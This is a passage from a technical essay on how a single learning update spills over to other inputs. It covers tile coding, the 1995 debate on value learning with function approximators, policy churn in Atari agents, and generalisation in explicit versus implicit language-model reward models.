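This works only because A and B each have one tile that the other lacks. Updates on A raise the weights of the three shared tiles and updates on B lower them, so these changes eventually cancel. The weight of each unshared tile changes only in updates on the input that has it. In the limit, the shared weights return to 0, while A's own tile has a weight of 1 and B's has −1. Albus gave the same explanation, that repetition eventually attaches large weights to the few features outside the overlap. *On the convergence of the Albus perceptron* later proved that his learning scheme converges.

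If A and B lay in the same four tiles, their shared estimate would jump between 1 and −1 forever. A reward model has the same problem if two proofs differ in one wrong step and none of its features differ between them. Learning is slow when the features barely separate two inputs. With 20 tilings and neighbouring cells that share 19 tiles, each update multiplies the error by 0.95, so the error takes 104 updates to fall below 0.01.

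The last column of the table also shows estimates of 1 or −1 in six cells that were not visited in training. These estimates come from the two unshared tiles, each of which extends 0.3 beyond the cell where it was trained. More training on A and B will not change them, whatever the true values in those six cells are.

These leftover estimates can lie outside the range of the training targets. Suppose B's target is 0 instead of −1. Alternating updates again fit both cells exactly, with weights of 4/7 on A's own tile, −3/7 on B's and 1/7 on each shared tile. The cell 0.3 to the right of B lies in B's own tile but in none of the other updated tiles, so its estimate is −3/7, or about −0.43, although no target was below 0.

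### Width, number and shape

A designer controls the spillover mainly through the width and shape of the tiles and the number of tilings. Wider tiles spread each update further. With evenly shifted tilings, the cell size is the tile width divided by the number of tilings, and this sets the finest distinction the model can make. Using many tilings with wide tiles therefore gives both long reach and fine distinctions.

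Sutton and Barto used a random walk with 1,000 states to compare one tiling, with tiles 200 states wide, against 50 tilings of the same tile width, each shifted 4 states from the last. They set the step sizes so that both learned at the same initial rate. The 50 tilings reached a lower error because the single tiling could only give one value to each block of 200 states.

They also tested how much the width of the receptive fields matters. The task was to learn a square wave, a function that jumps from one flat level to another and back, from examples drawn evenly along a line. The narrow, medium and broad features all had about the same density, roughly 50 over the length of the line. After 10 examples the three estimates were very different. The narrow features produced narrow bumps around the training points, and the broad ones produced a wide, smooth hill. After 10,240 examples the three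 estimates were almost the same, and even the broad features reproduced the sharp jumps fairly well. Weatherwax re-ran the experiment in 2005 and got similar results.

The experiment shows that even very wide spillover can leave little error. But its conditions were favourable, since the targets never changed and the examples covered the whole line. If Sutton and Barto had taken no examples from part of the line, nothing would have corrected the changes that spilled into it.

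With more than one input variable, the spread of an update also depends on the shape of the tiles. An update spreads farther along the length of a long tile than across it. In the extreme case, a tile is a stripe that ignores one variable. Sutton and Barto point out that a model with only horizontal and vertical stripes can't learn a special value for one combination of coordinates, just as separate features for angle and velocity failed in the pole-balancing example. Adding some rectangular tiles, which depend on both variables, makes such combinations learnable.

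The direction of the shift between tilings also affects the spillover. In Albus's two-variable example, which shifts every tiling equally in both directions, some cells that touch at a corner share three of their four tiles and others share two. With more tilings, updates spread in diagonal streaks. For two variables, Sutton and Barto instead recommend shifting each tiling three times as far in one direction as in the other, which makes the spread rounder.

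### Hashing

With many input variables, tile coding, like a lookup table, needs too much memory. Albus expected a practical robot to have at least 10 variables, with perhaps 30 distinguishable values each, which gives 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, combinations. His solution was hashing, in which a fixed but random-looking rule assigns each tile to one of a much smaller number of memory locations. When two tiles get the same location (a collision), they share a weight.

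A collision links inputs that may be unrelated. In the example with four tilings, suppose one of cell A's tiles shares a memory location with a tile at the far end of the line. The first update on A then also raises the values of four cells at the far end by 0.25 each. Spillover between neighbouring inputs often helps because their true values are often similar, but we have no such reason to expect a collision to help.

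Albus calculated how often two unrelated inputs share memory locations when each input activates 20 tiles and the memory has 2,000 locations. They share none 82 per cent of the time, one 16.5 per cent of the time, and two or more about 1.7 per cent of the time. Each shared location passes on a twentieth of a correction, so an unrelated input receives 1 per cent of the correction on average. With 20,000 locations, only 2 per cent of unrelated pairs share any location.

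He concluded that CMAC could ignore collisions, because they act like any other overlap and repeated training corrects them. Training corrects the errors only for inputs that keep appearing in the data, although at other inputs corrections of opposite sign partly cancel. Sutton and Barto report that hashing often cuts memory by a large factor with little loss of performance, because most tasks need fine distinctions in only a small part of the input space.

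### The best breadth changes during training

Sherstov and Stone (2005), in *Function Approximation via Tile Coding*, separated the effect of spillover from the effect of what a model can represent. They proved that, with one input variable, tile codings with the same cell size can represent exactly the same functions, regardless of the number of tilings. The four tilings in the worked example can therefore represent any function that a table with one entry per cell can, and they differ from the table only in how each update spreads.

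In Sherstov and Stone's test task, an agent crosses a grid of 10 by 4 squares to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. At each step it picks a direction and a number between 0 and 1 that determines how likely it is to move in that direction. The best number is different in every square. Sherstov and Stone used tile coding only for this number, with separate tiles for every square and direction. They compared 1, 3 and 6 tilings while keeping the cell size the same, so more tilings meant wider tiles, and each update affected a wider range of numbers.

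Early on, whether broad spillover helped depended on the rewards and the step size. When the agent lost 100 points for a fall, the learners with more tilings improved faster, because one fall lowered the estimates for a range of numbers and the agent soon learned to avoid that direction. When the only reward was 100 points at the goal, falls carried no penalty, so broad spillover no longer had this advantage. It didn't help at a step size of 0.5, but it still helped at 0.1 and 0.05, because with small steps an agent without spillover has to try each good number many times before its estimate catches up.

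Late in training, the order reversed. With the fall penalty, the single tiling was reliably best from about episode 55,000, followed by three tilings and then six, though they differed by only a few percentage points. The same pattern appeared on a grid more than six times as large.

This seems to conflict with Sutton and Barto's square-wave example, where width had little effect on the final result. The difference is probably because Sherstov and Stone's agent kept receiving errors. Its moves had random outcomes, its targets included its own changing estimates, and its step size stayed constant, so updates kept disturbing neighbouring estimates that were already nearly right.

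Sherstov and Stone then let the breadth vary. Their method records the size of recent errors around each state and action. It spreads an update widely where estimates are still changing a lot and narrowly where they have settled. It outperformed all three fixed settings from episode 450 to episode 49,000. After that the single tiling overtook it, because the estimates kept drifting slowly and the method was too slow to narrow the updates.

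*Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* instead starts with four large tiles and splits them in half as learning proceeds. A split happens after 50 updates in a row without a new lowest error for the tile being updated. The method splits either the tile where this would change the value estimates most or the tile where it would most often change the agent's preferred action.

The paper tests the method on two tasks. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. In puddle world, an agent crosses a square to a goal while avoiding two puddles that carry a penalty. Of 18 fixed tile codings, only six learned a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) on mountain car in the time available, and only seven did on puddle world. The adaptive method learned good policies on both with a single set of parameters. Splitting by preferred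 action worked better than splitting by value. Splitting by value put many small tiles inside the puddles, where the values change steeply but the best action is mostly the same.

The paper also tested whether the advantage came from the final tiles or from the order in which the learner acquired them. The learner started again with the final tiles and all weights at zero, and trained without any splitting. It learned much more slowly, so the broad spillover at the start had evidently helped too. Both tasks were small, however, and the learner had an exact model of each environment, which few practical systems have.

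### Boyan and Moore against Sutton

In 1995, researchers disagreed about whether value learning with function approximators could be trusted at all. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Boyan and Moore tested value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recomputes each state's cost from the estimated costs of its neighbours, with various function approximators in place of its lookup table. They fitted each approximator to a fixed sample of states, used it to compute new targets for those states, and repeated these steps.

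Their simplest task was a square in which each step of 0.05 costs 0.5 and the goal is in the top-right corner. The true cost of reaching the goal from a point (x, y) is 20 − 10x − 10y, so even a linear model can represent it exactly. They also tested the square with puddles and a version of the mountain car task.

| Task | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Locally weighted regression | Neural network |
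| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain square | Lucky | Diverged | Converged | Lucky |
| Square with puddles | Not tested | Not tested | Diverged | Diverged |
| Car on the hill | Not tested | Not tested | Converged | Diverged |

Boyan and Moore call a run "lucky" if it ended with an optimal policy even though the estimates along the way were wrong. Linear regression took more than 500 rounds to reach an optimal policy this way. Quadratic regression is more flexible and always fitted the targets more closely, yet it diverged. In the early rounds, the correct cost estimates are flat over most of the square and bend down near the goal. A quadratic curve can't match that shape, and the best fit put the costs too low in the corner opposite the goal. The next round used those low costs as targets, which made walking away from the goal look better. The error grew from round to round, and the final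 policy did the opposite of what it should have done.

Boyan and Moore proposed a safer method called Grow-Support. It starts from the goal and adds a state to the training set only after a rollout, a simulated run from that state, confirms that the agent can reach the goal at the estimated cost. It found near-optimal policies in every combination they had tried.

Sutton published a reply a year later under the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and reported good results on all three tasks. He used tile coding, with 5 tilings of 5 by 5 tiles for the puddles and 10 tilings of 9 by 9 for the car. His agent learned from the states it passed through instead of a fixed sample. It used sarsa, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value for each action in each state.

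His agent also learned a harder task, the acrobot, a two-part robot that has to swing its feet above a bar like a gymnast, using only its middle joint. The state has four variables, and he used 48 tilings with 18,648 tiles in total. Only 12 tilings used all four variables. The others ignored one, two or three of them, so their updates spread across every value of the ignored variables.

Sutton also tested the suggestion that agents should learn from complete outcomes instead of their own estimates. He varied a setting that blends the two and combined his results with those of two earlier studies. In all four tasks, learning from complete outcomes alone performed worst. This is consistent with the success of Grow-Support, which used rollouts in tasks without randomness to decide which states were ready for training.

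Sutton showed that value learning with shared features could work on the tasks where Boyan and Moore had seen it fail. He changed the function approximator, the learning algorithm and the choice of training states together, so his results don't show why it worked. Local features can't be the whole explanation, because locally weighted regression is also highly local and it diverged on the square with puddles, even though it could fit the true costs there almost perfectly.

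Theory explained part of the difference. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995) proved convergence for a class of approximators that includes k-nearest-neighbour, which estimates each value by averaging the targets of the most similar training examples. An average can't go beyond the targets it combines, so fitting can't magnify errors as quadratic regression did. Tile coding lacks this protection, as the estimate of −0.43 in the worked example shows. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy later proved a convergence theorem that covers tile coding when the agent's behaviour is fixed, but Sutton's agent changed its behaviour as it learned.

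In 1996, Davies still described the usual ways of combining neural networks with value iteration as often unstable, citing Boyan and Moore. He instead interpolated between points on a coarse grid, a form of local averaging already proven to converge.

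## Measuring the effect of one gradient step in neural networks

A neural network learns its features as well as the weights on them, so the spillover formula for linear models no longer holds exactly. For a small step it still holds approximately. Write f(x) for the network's estimate and ∇f(x) for its gradient, the list of how much the estimate changes per unit of change in each parameter. For squared error, a gradient step on x adds α δ ∇f(x) to the parameters, and to first order

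change in f(x′) ≈ α × δ × ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the feature vector. In a linear model, the two are identical. Researchers call the inner product of the gradients at two inputs the neural tangent kernel, after a 2018 paper by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler on networks with infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the kernel stays fixed during training, so the network learns like a linear model with a very large number of fixed features.

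In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the network learns. For example, the tiny network f(x) = a × w × x has two parameters, a and w. If both start at 1 and an input of 1 has a target of 4, the error is 3. Both entries of the gradient at that input are 1, so the input's kernel with itself is 2, and with a step size of 0.1 the formula predicts that the estimate will rise by 0.6. The update actually raises both parameters to 1.3 and the estimate to 1.69, a rise of 0.69. The kernel is now 3.38, so for the same error the next update would move every estimate about 69 per cent more. In a network with many neurons, the kernel can grow for some pairs of inputs and shrink for others, so training also changes which inputs an update affects.

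If the error at x′ is δ′, the update changes half the squared error there by about −α × δ × δ′ × ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). When the kernel ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) is positive, the update therefore reduces the squared error at x′ if δ and δ′ have the same sign and increases it if they have opposite signs. Bengio and colleagues defined interference as the gradient alignment of the two examples, which is the product of the two errors and the kernel. For preference pairs, the same formulas apply, with ∇f replaced by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' scores.

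Developers rarely take plain gradient steps. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter and carry over part of the previous steps, so the actual change at x′ can differ greatly from the kernel's prediction. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) points this out and measures the change directly, by taking one step and recomputing the outputs. Most of the studies below do the same. They date from 2019 to 2024 and cover image classifiers and agents that learn simple control tasks or video games.

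### Similar inputs move more than dissimilar ones

In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2019) measure how one gradient step on an input x changes the network's output at another input x′. They divide the size of the change at x′ by the size of the change at x. A network is locally elastic if this ratio is large when x and x′ are similar and shrinks gradually as they become less alike.

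Consider, by contrast, a linear model whose features are two raw input variables and a constant. An update at (3, 0) changes the estimate at (−3, 0) by 80 per cent as much as at (3, 0), in the opposite direction, even though the two points lie on opposite sides of the origin.

He and Su derive the corresponding ratio for a network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and fixed output weights. The hidden layer uses ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive. The ratio is then approximately the linear one multiplied by the share of the neurons active at x that are also active at x′, which resembles counting shared tiles in tile coding. With many random neurons, about 20 per cent of those active at (3, 0) are also active at (−3, 0), so the change there drops from 80 per cent to 16 per cent.

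The same formula shows that spillover follows distance only when inputs are of similar size. After an update at (3, 0), the estimate at (6, 0), which is farther out in the same direction, moves 1.8 times as much as the estimate at (3, 0) itself. The two points share about 95 per cent of their active neurons. This dependence on input size may be why He and Su got much weaker results when they didn't normalise their data.

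They tested the idea on two artificial problems, one with two interwoven curves on the surface of a ring and the other with two nested diamond-shaped walls. On each problem, they trained a ReLU network and a linear network of the same size to tell the two shapes apart. They then compared the spillover between points on one shape with the distance between those points along the curve or wall.

| Problem | Correlation with distance, ReLU network | Correlation with distance, linear network |
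| --- | --- | --- |
| Interwoven curves | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Nested walls | −0.92 | −0.14 |

The average ratio on the curves was 0.44 for the ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one, so the ReLU network's updates were also more local overall.

The evidence from real images is less clear. He and Su updated ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on a photograph of a tabby cat. Its prediction for a tiger cat changed about 15 times as much as its prediction for a warplane, even though the warplane's pixels were closer to the tabby's. Over 50 such updates, a statistical test found significantly larger changes for tiger cats than for warplanes. But the paper also reports the average ratio of each image's change to the tabby's change, and this was lower for tiger cats (4.4) than for warplanes (6.6). The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but a few updates that barely changed the tabby's own prediction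 could inflate an average of ratios.

He and Su also used the ratios to sort images into groups without labels. They trained a network to separate a mixture of two digits from other digits, recorded how much an update on each image changed the network's outputs for the others, and grouped images whose outputs moved together. This separated 5s from 9s with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a linear network. It separated 3s from 5s with 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance, compared with 58 per cent for the linear network. On colour photographs, most results were between 50 and 60 per cent.

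The digit experiment shows how learning changes the kernel. He and Su repeated the sorting with random starting weights instead of trained ones. The trained weights gave better groups in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered six pairs of digits and two measures of spillover. Training had evidently made updates on one digit carry over more to images of the same digit, even though the network was never given labels for the individual digits.

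### Policy churn

Spillover can be small at most inputs and still change many decisions. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari games from screen images. In each state, the agent's network estimates the value of every action, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Policy churn is the share of states in which the highest-valued action changes after an update.

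The paper measures how much the policy changes in a state by summing the absolute changes in the action probabilities and dividing by two. If the agent always takes its highest-valued action, the result is 1 when that action changes and 0 when it doesn't, so the average over states is the share of states where the action changed. Schaul and colleagues measured this by comparing the network with a copy from one update earlier, on states from the agent's stored experience.

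Two agents were tested on 15 games. DoubleDQN has 1.7 million parameters and learns from 32 stored moves at a time. R2D2 has 5.5 million parameters and a memory of earlier frames, and it learns from 2,560 moves at a time. On average, one update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and about 6 per cent for R2D2. Over the 10 million updates in a typical training run, an agent like DoubleDQN changes its preferred action in the average state about a million times.

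When measured, DoubleDQN took about one update to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of states, far fewer than most specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, on which DoubleDQN is based, how many updates this would take. The median answer was 1,000, and the answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000.

Much of this change does not improve the agent's play or accumulate over updates. In Pong, the agent's preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after its play had stopped improving. In R2D2, the share of states in which two versions of the agent preferred different actions rose quickly with the number of updates between them, then levelled off, usually at 20 to 60 per cent. After 100 updates, the agent generally differed from its starting version only slightly more than it did after 20. Many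 of the changes must therefore have reversed earlier ones or kept occurring in the same states.

### What causes the churn

Schaul and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to find out why the agent switched actions. Redundancy, where many actions in a game do the same thing and switching between them is harmless, did not appear to be the main cause. Most switches were not between equivalent actions, and giving the agent extra redundant actions made little difference.

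The churn might also have come from changes in the data as the agent's behaviour changed. To test this, the researchers trained an agent for 50 million frames and then continued training it on games played by a frozen copy. The churn stayed high. It also stayed at a similar level when they replaced the moving targets of temporal-difference learning with the total rewards the frozen copy had collected. This second test is more relevant to reward models because it shows that fixed targets don't prevent churn.

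Two changes reduced the churn. Advantage learning, a training rule that widens the gaps between action values by lowering all but the best, cut it substantially, so small gaps were part of the cause. Freezing every layer except the last, which left a linear model on features the network had already learned, reduced it the most. Training two layers instead of one brought most of the churn back, and training more layers added a little more.

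They also built a series of learners for Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. The learners ranged from an exact calculation on a table to a miniature version of DQN. Of the factors they varied, using a function approximator had by far the closest link to churn. After the miniature agent had learned the game, most of the remaining changes were in states where the choice of action did not affect the result.

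Schaul and colleagues hypothesise that churn requires both noisy updates and a non-linear function approximator in which any update can affect any state. This is consistent with the experiments and with a preliminary test on handwritten digits. While a classifier learned to recognise the digits, the average image changed label about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, so each update changed the labels of 0.1 to 1 per cent of images on average.

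A reward model is trained on fixed labels, like the digit classifier and the agent trained on observed rewards. It is probably more like the agent when the labels are noisy and the responses are close in quality, and more like the classifier when one response is clearly better. This is a guess, since Schaul and colleagues didn't test reward models.

Churn also helped agents explore. Agents usually take occasional random actions to try moves they would otherwise miss. Without these random actions, DoubleDQN still learned many games well, because its changing preferences led it to try different actions anyway. When it also had to act on an old copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Updating the acting copy about every 1,000 gradient steps kept most of the benefit, so the agents changed their preferences far more often than exploration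 required.

### Why the two findings about linear models are compatible

He and Su found that linear models spread updates more widely than neural networks do, and Schaul and colleagues found that updates to linear models change far fewer decisions. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities, namely how widely an update spreads and how many decisions it changes.

Suppose a state has two actions with values of 5.00 and 5.01, and an update elsewhere raises the first value by 0.02, which changes the preferred action. In another state the values are 5 and 8, and the same update raises the first by 2. This change is a hundred times larger, but the preferred action stays the same. He and Su's ratio would mostly reflect the second change, while policy churn counts only the first. Raising all the values in a state by the same amount, however large, would also cause no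 churn.

The linear models also differed. He and Su's worked on raw inputs, so two distant points could have a large inner product. Schaul and colleagues kept the features that a deep network had learned over 50 million frames. Tile coding is also linear, but its updates are strictly local because its features are. He and Su's experiments therefore compare raw inputs with learned non-linear features, and provide little evidence about linear models in general.

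Step size also matters, because it affects policy churn but cancels out of He and Su's ratio, as in the linear case. A network's kernel is the sum of one inner product per layer. Freezing every layer but the last leaves only the last layer's term, so a plain gradient step of the same size also changes the output at the updated input less. This explanation of the difference is plausible but untested, because neither paper computed both measures on the same networks.

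The more informative measure for a reward model depends on how developers use the scores. If a system picks the best of several responses, a tiny change can alter its choice between two that are nearly tied, but this does little harm if they are about equally good. A large change matters more when it lifts a bad response above good ones.

### Measuring harm

Neither the elasticity ratio nor policy churn distinguishes harmful changes from helpful ones. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* defines interference as any fall in average total reward after an update, measured by running the policies from before and after the update many times in a simulator. A few very bad updates can ruin an agent even when the average over all updates looks harmless, so the paper reports the average over the worst tenth.

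In the pole-balancing task, the last layer and the inner layers of a network were updated separately. The worst tenth of last-layer updates lowered expected reward by an average of 18.2, compared with 5.1 for the inner layers. Using a smaller step size for the last layer reduced that layer's average drop to 14.1.

Two differences may explain why this result, too, seems to conflict with that of Schaul and colleagues, who saw the churn drop when they trained only the last layer. They counted all changes of preference, most of which had little effect on the score, and they kept the features fixed. In the pole-balancing network the features kept changing, so the last layer had to keep adapting to them. It is unclear how much each difference contributed.

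Running a simulator after every update takes a lot of computation, and many tasks have no simulator. Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore used a sample of stored transitions to estimate the average rise in squared temporal-difference error after an update, counting a fall as zero. This takes less computation than gradient alignment, which needs a gradient for every stored transition and is accurate only for small steps.

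To test whether the measure predicts anything useful, they trained 360 agents with target networks and 360 without. A target network is an older copy of the agent's network, used to compute the training targets so that they stay fixed for a while. Among agents with target networks, those with more interference also fell further below their own best earlier performance. Networks with larger hidden layers tended to have more interference and larger drops. Many agents without target networks were so unstable that they had learned little for an update to damage.

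The correlation doesn't prove that interference caused the falls, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for exploration or for the mix of stored data. In pole balancing, target networks increased interference in the earlier paper but reduced it in the later one. The papers define interference differently, and the later one also holds the agent's behaviour fixed for hundreds of updates at a time. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

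### Networks that learn almost like a lookup table

Lyle and colleagues asked how broadly a network's updates spread after long training, and whether this depends on the training method. They took a set of states, made one update for each, and recorded how much that update changed the estimates for all the others. The results form a table with one row per update and one column per state. The update rank is the number of substantially different patterns among the rows.

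For a lookup table, every row is different and the rank is as high as possible. If all states share a single parameter, the rows are multiples of one another and the rank is 1. When calculating the rank, Lyle and colleagues ignore components too small to matter.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, agents trained by temporal differences started with a low update rank and ended with a high one. By then, their updates resembled those of a lookup table, and the agents generalised less between states than a network with random weights. Agents trained without reward kept a low rank. The researchers then compared value networks with policy networks on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. A policy network outputs action probabilities directly, and training raises the probabilities of actions that turned out well. One update to a policy network changed its behaviour across many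 states. Value networks trained purely by temporal differences had the highest update rank, at least early in training.

Lyle and colleagues trace the difference to the order in which temporal-difference learning picks up information. They split the value function into components, some of which change little from one state to the next, while others jump up and down. For a lookup table, the error in a component shrinks over time t in proportion to

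exp( −t (1 − γλ) )

where γ is the discount and λ is close to 1 for a smooth component and close to −1 for one that flips at every step. With a discount of 0.99, the exponent is −0.01t at one extreme and −1.99t at the other, so the jumpiest component converges 199 times faster than the smoothest. A network that has to fit sharp differences between neighbouring states first learns features that keep those states apart. If the targets are the total rewards actually observed, every component converges at the same rate.

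The derivation is exact only for tables, but the experiments support extending it to networks as an approximation. It suggests that reward models should be less prone to this problem because their targets are fixed labels. Their updates may therefore spread more broadly than those of a value network of the same size, which could help or hurt.

Updates can have a high rank and still spill over a lot. In the four-tiling example, an update on cell A moves cell B by three quarters as much, and an update on B does the same to A. The table for these two cells has rows (1, 0.75) and (0.75, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, the same as for a lookup table. The nearly table-like agents in Lyle and colleagues' study could therefore have had the rapid policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured in similar agents. Small changes in many different patterns are enough to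 reverse the ranking of actions whose values are almost equal.

### Attempts to reduce the spread

Albus limited interference by making each input activate only a few features, and the same idea works in neural networks. A hidden representation is sparse if most of its entries are zero for any given input. *Towards a practical measure of interference* trained its pole-balancing network with a penalty that encourages sparsity. The interference from the worst last-layer updates dropped from 18.2 to 5.1, about the same as the inner layers had caused without the penalty, and the agent performed somewhat better.

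Lyle and colleagues cite experiments on classic control tasks where fixed local features, in the form of tile coding, made value learning faster and more stable but reduced generalization to new states. That reduction would be a serious drawback in a reward model.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, penalise the spillover directly instead of changing the features. They worry that churn compounds. A change in the value estimates alters which actions look best, the policy then changes in states outside the batch, and both changes distort the next update. At each step, their method corrects the network on one batch and penalises changes to its outputs on a second.

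The tests covered small Atari-like games, simulated robots and learning from fixed data sets. In the reported results, the method reduced churn and either sped up learning or improved final performance, with larger benefits for wider and deeper networks. The second batch adds computation to every step. The penalty also applies to helpful and harmful spillover alike, so a strong one would suppress generalisation that the agent needs.

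Liu and colleagues trained networks to be robust to future updates. Their method makes several trial updates on different samples, then moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the error after all of them. This encourages helpful spillover as well as discouraging interference. In pole balancing and the acrobot task without target networks, the method reduced interference and made learning more stable. Neither using batches 10 to 40 times larger nor directly maximising gradient alignment helped nearly as much. The main drawback is complexity, since each change to the network depends on a series of trial updates.

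Lyle and colleagues tried to restore the generalisation that temporal-difference learning had removed. After training an agent, they taught a fresh network to imitate it, which is called distillation. The new network never had to fit the misleading targets from early in training. Its choices were more stable than the original agent's when the researchers added noise to the screen image. Distilled policy networks also scored significantly better than the originals on unseen levels in five of the Procgen games, though the benefit was small in other games.

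More recent work connects churn to the loss of plasticity, a network's tendency to get worse at learning new things as training goes on. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Berseth and three colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in agents that must keep learning as their tasks change. Developers who keep adding preference pairs to a reward model may face a similar problem, but a penalty on churn would also limit the corrections that those pairs are meant to spread.

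## Controlled tests on language-model reward models

The measurements so far came from image classifiers and game-playing agents, but researchers have also tested reward models built from language models. In the most informative tests, they trained pairs of models that differed in only one factor, so they could attribute any difference between the finished models to that factor.

### Two ways to get a reward from a language model

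At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden representation and uses it to assign a probability to every possible next token. Developers can turn such a model into a reward model in two ways.

An explicit reward model applies a linear scoring layer u to the hidden representation h(x, y) of the whole prompt and response:

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

An implicit reward model has no scoring layer. Its reward measures how much the log-probability of the response has risen above that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training:

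r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives the response, and β is a constant that sets the scale. If training doubles the probability of a response, its reward rises from 0 to 0.69β. This reward is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A language model trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model.

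The two kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Yet several groups had found that implicit models were worse at ranking responses they hadn't seen in training. To explain this, Razin and colleagues studied how a single update spreads.

### One update on a preference pair

They first assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. The linear formula for preference pairs then applies exactly to the explicit model. After an update on the pair (y⁺, y⁻), the reward for any other response z to a prompt x′ changes by

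α (1 − p) × ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) )·h(x′, z)

The words of a response affect its reward only through the response's hidden representation. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so an update that raises the reward for "yes" also tends to raise it for "certainly".

In the implicit model, the final layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the formula has one term for each pairing of a token in z with a token in either training response. Each term is the inner product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. Terms for the chosen response are added, terms for the rejected response are subtracted, and the total is multiplied by α (1 − p) β².

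The coefficient starts at 1 if the two tokens are the same and at 0 if they differ. One then subtracts the probability of each token in the other's position and adds the probability that two tokens drawn at random from the model's predictions, one at each position, would match. The result is positive for identical tokens. For different tokens, it is likely to be negative when each would be a probable choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

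Suppose a model answers a question with one word, and its probabilities are 0.4 for "yes", 0.3 for "certainly", 0.2 for "no" and 0.1 for "nope". Two random draws match with a probability of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.3. The coefficient for "yes" compared with itself is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5. For "certainly" compared with "yes" it is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. If a preference pair has "yes" as the chosen answer and "no" as the rejected one, the net effect on each word is the first coefficient minus the second:

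| Word | Compared with "yes" (chosen) | Compared with "no" (rejected) | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| certainly | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| nope | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The reward for "certainly" falls even though the word means the same as the chosen answer, and the reward for "nope" falls by the same amount. This happens because the update raises the weights for "yes", lowers those for "no" and does not change those for the other words. The other words' probabilities change only by the common factor that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

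Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalises the example. It assumes fixed hidden representations, training responses of one token each, a small enough step size, and training data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, both learn to fit the training data, but the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training stays at 0.5 however long it trains, because the two tokens' rewards start equal and always change by the same amount.

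The explicit model can do better. One direction in representation space separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. The theorem guarantees that the explicit model will eventually rank correctly any new pair that this direction ranks correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the direction ranks new pairs correctly, which depends on how the language model arranged its representations beforehand.

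In the theorem, the implicit model fails when responses use new wording. However, Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise to unseen prompts when the responses are the same as in training.

### The agree/disagree experiment

Because real responses are longer than one token and developers usually train the whole network, Razin and colleagues tested the prediction while training all the parameters. They trained on 80 prompts and tested on 40, each asking a language model whether it agrees with a statement. The chosen response always expressed agreement in one of four fixed wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected response expressed disagreement, for example "My judgement: no". After training, they replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

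They trained both kinds of reward model from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and ran each configuration three times. Both kinds ranked every original pair correctly, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 1.0, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the test prompts. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

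An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned to reward disagreement more than agreement when the wording was new. The one-token theorem predicts only a tie. The opening words may account for much of the difference between that prediction and the result. Two of the four rejected wordings in training began with "My", and so did both of the paraphrases that expressed agreement. An implicit model that has learned to make "My" less likely at the start of a response will give those paraphrases a lower reward whatever follows. The experiment shows that the spillover can have the wrong sign, but its size probably depends on the few phrases chosen.

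The explicit models succeeded largely because of the language models they started with. Before any reward training, Razin and colleagues computed the widest-margin direction from the original responses. This direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97 per cent of them in the others. The same mechanism could spread an error if the representations grouped responses by something irrelevant, such as length.

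### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then trained reward models on ordinary preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One training set contained 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat responses. The other contained 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They tested the models on held-out pairs from both and on the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench, a standard set of labelled pairs for testing reward models. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the chat responses. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

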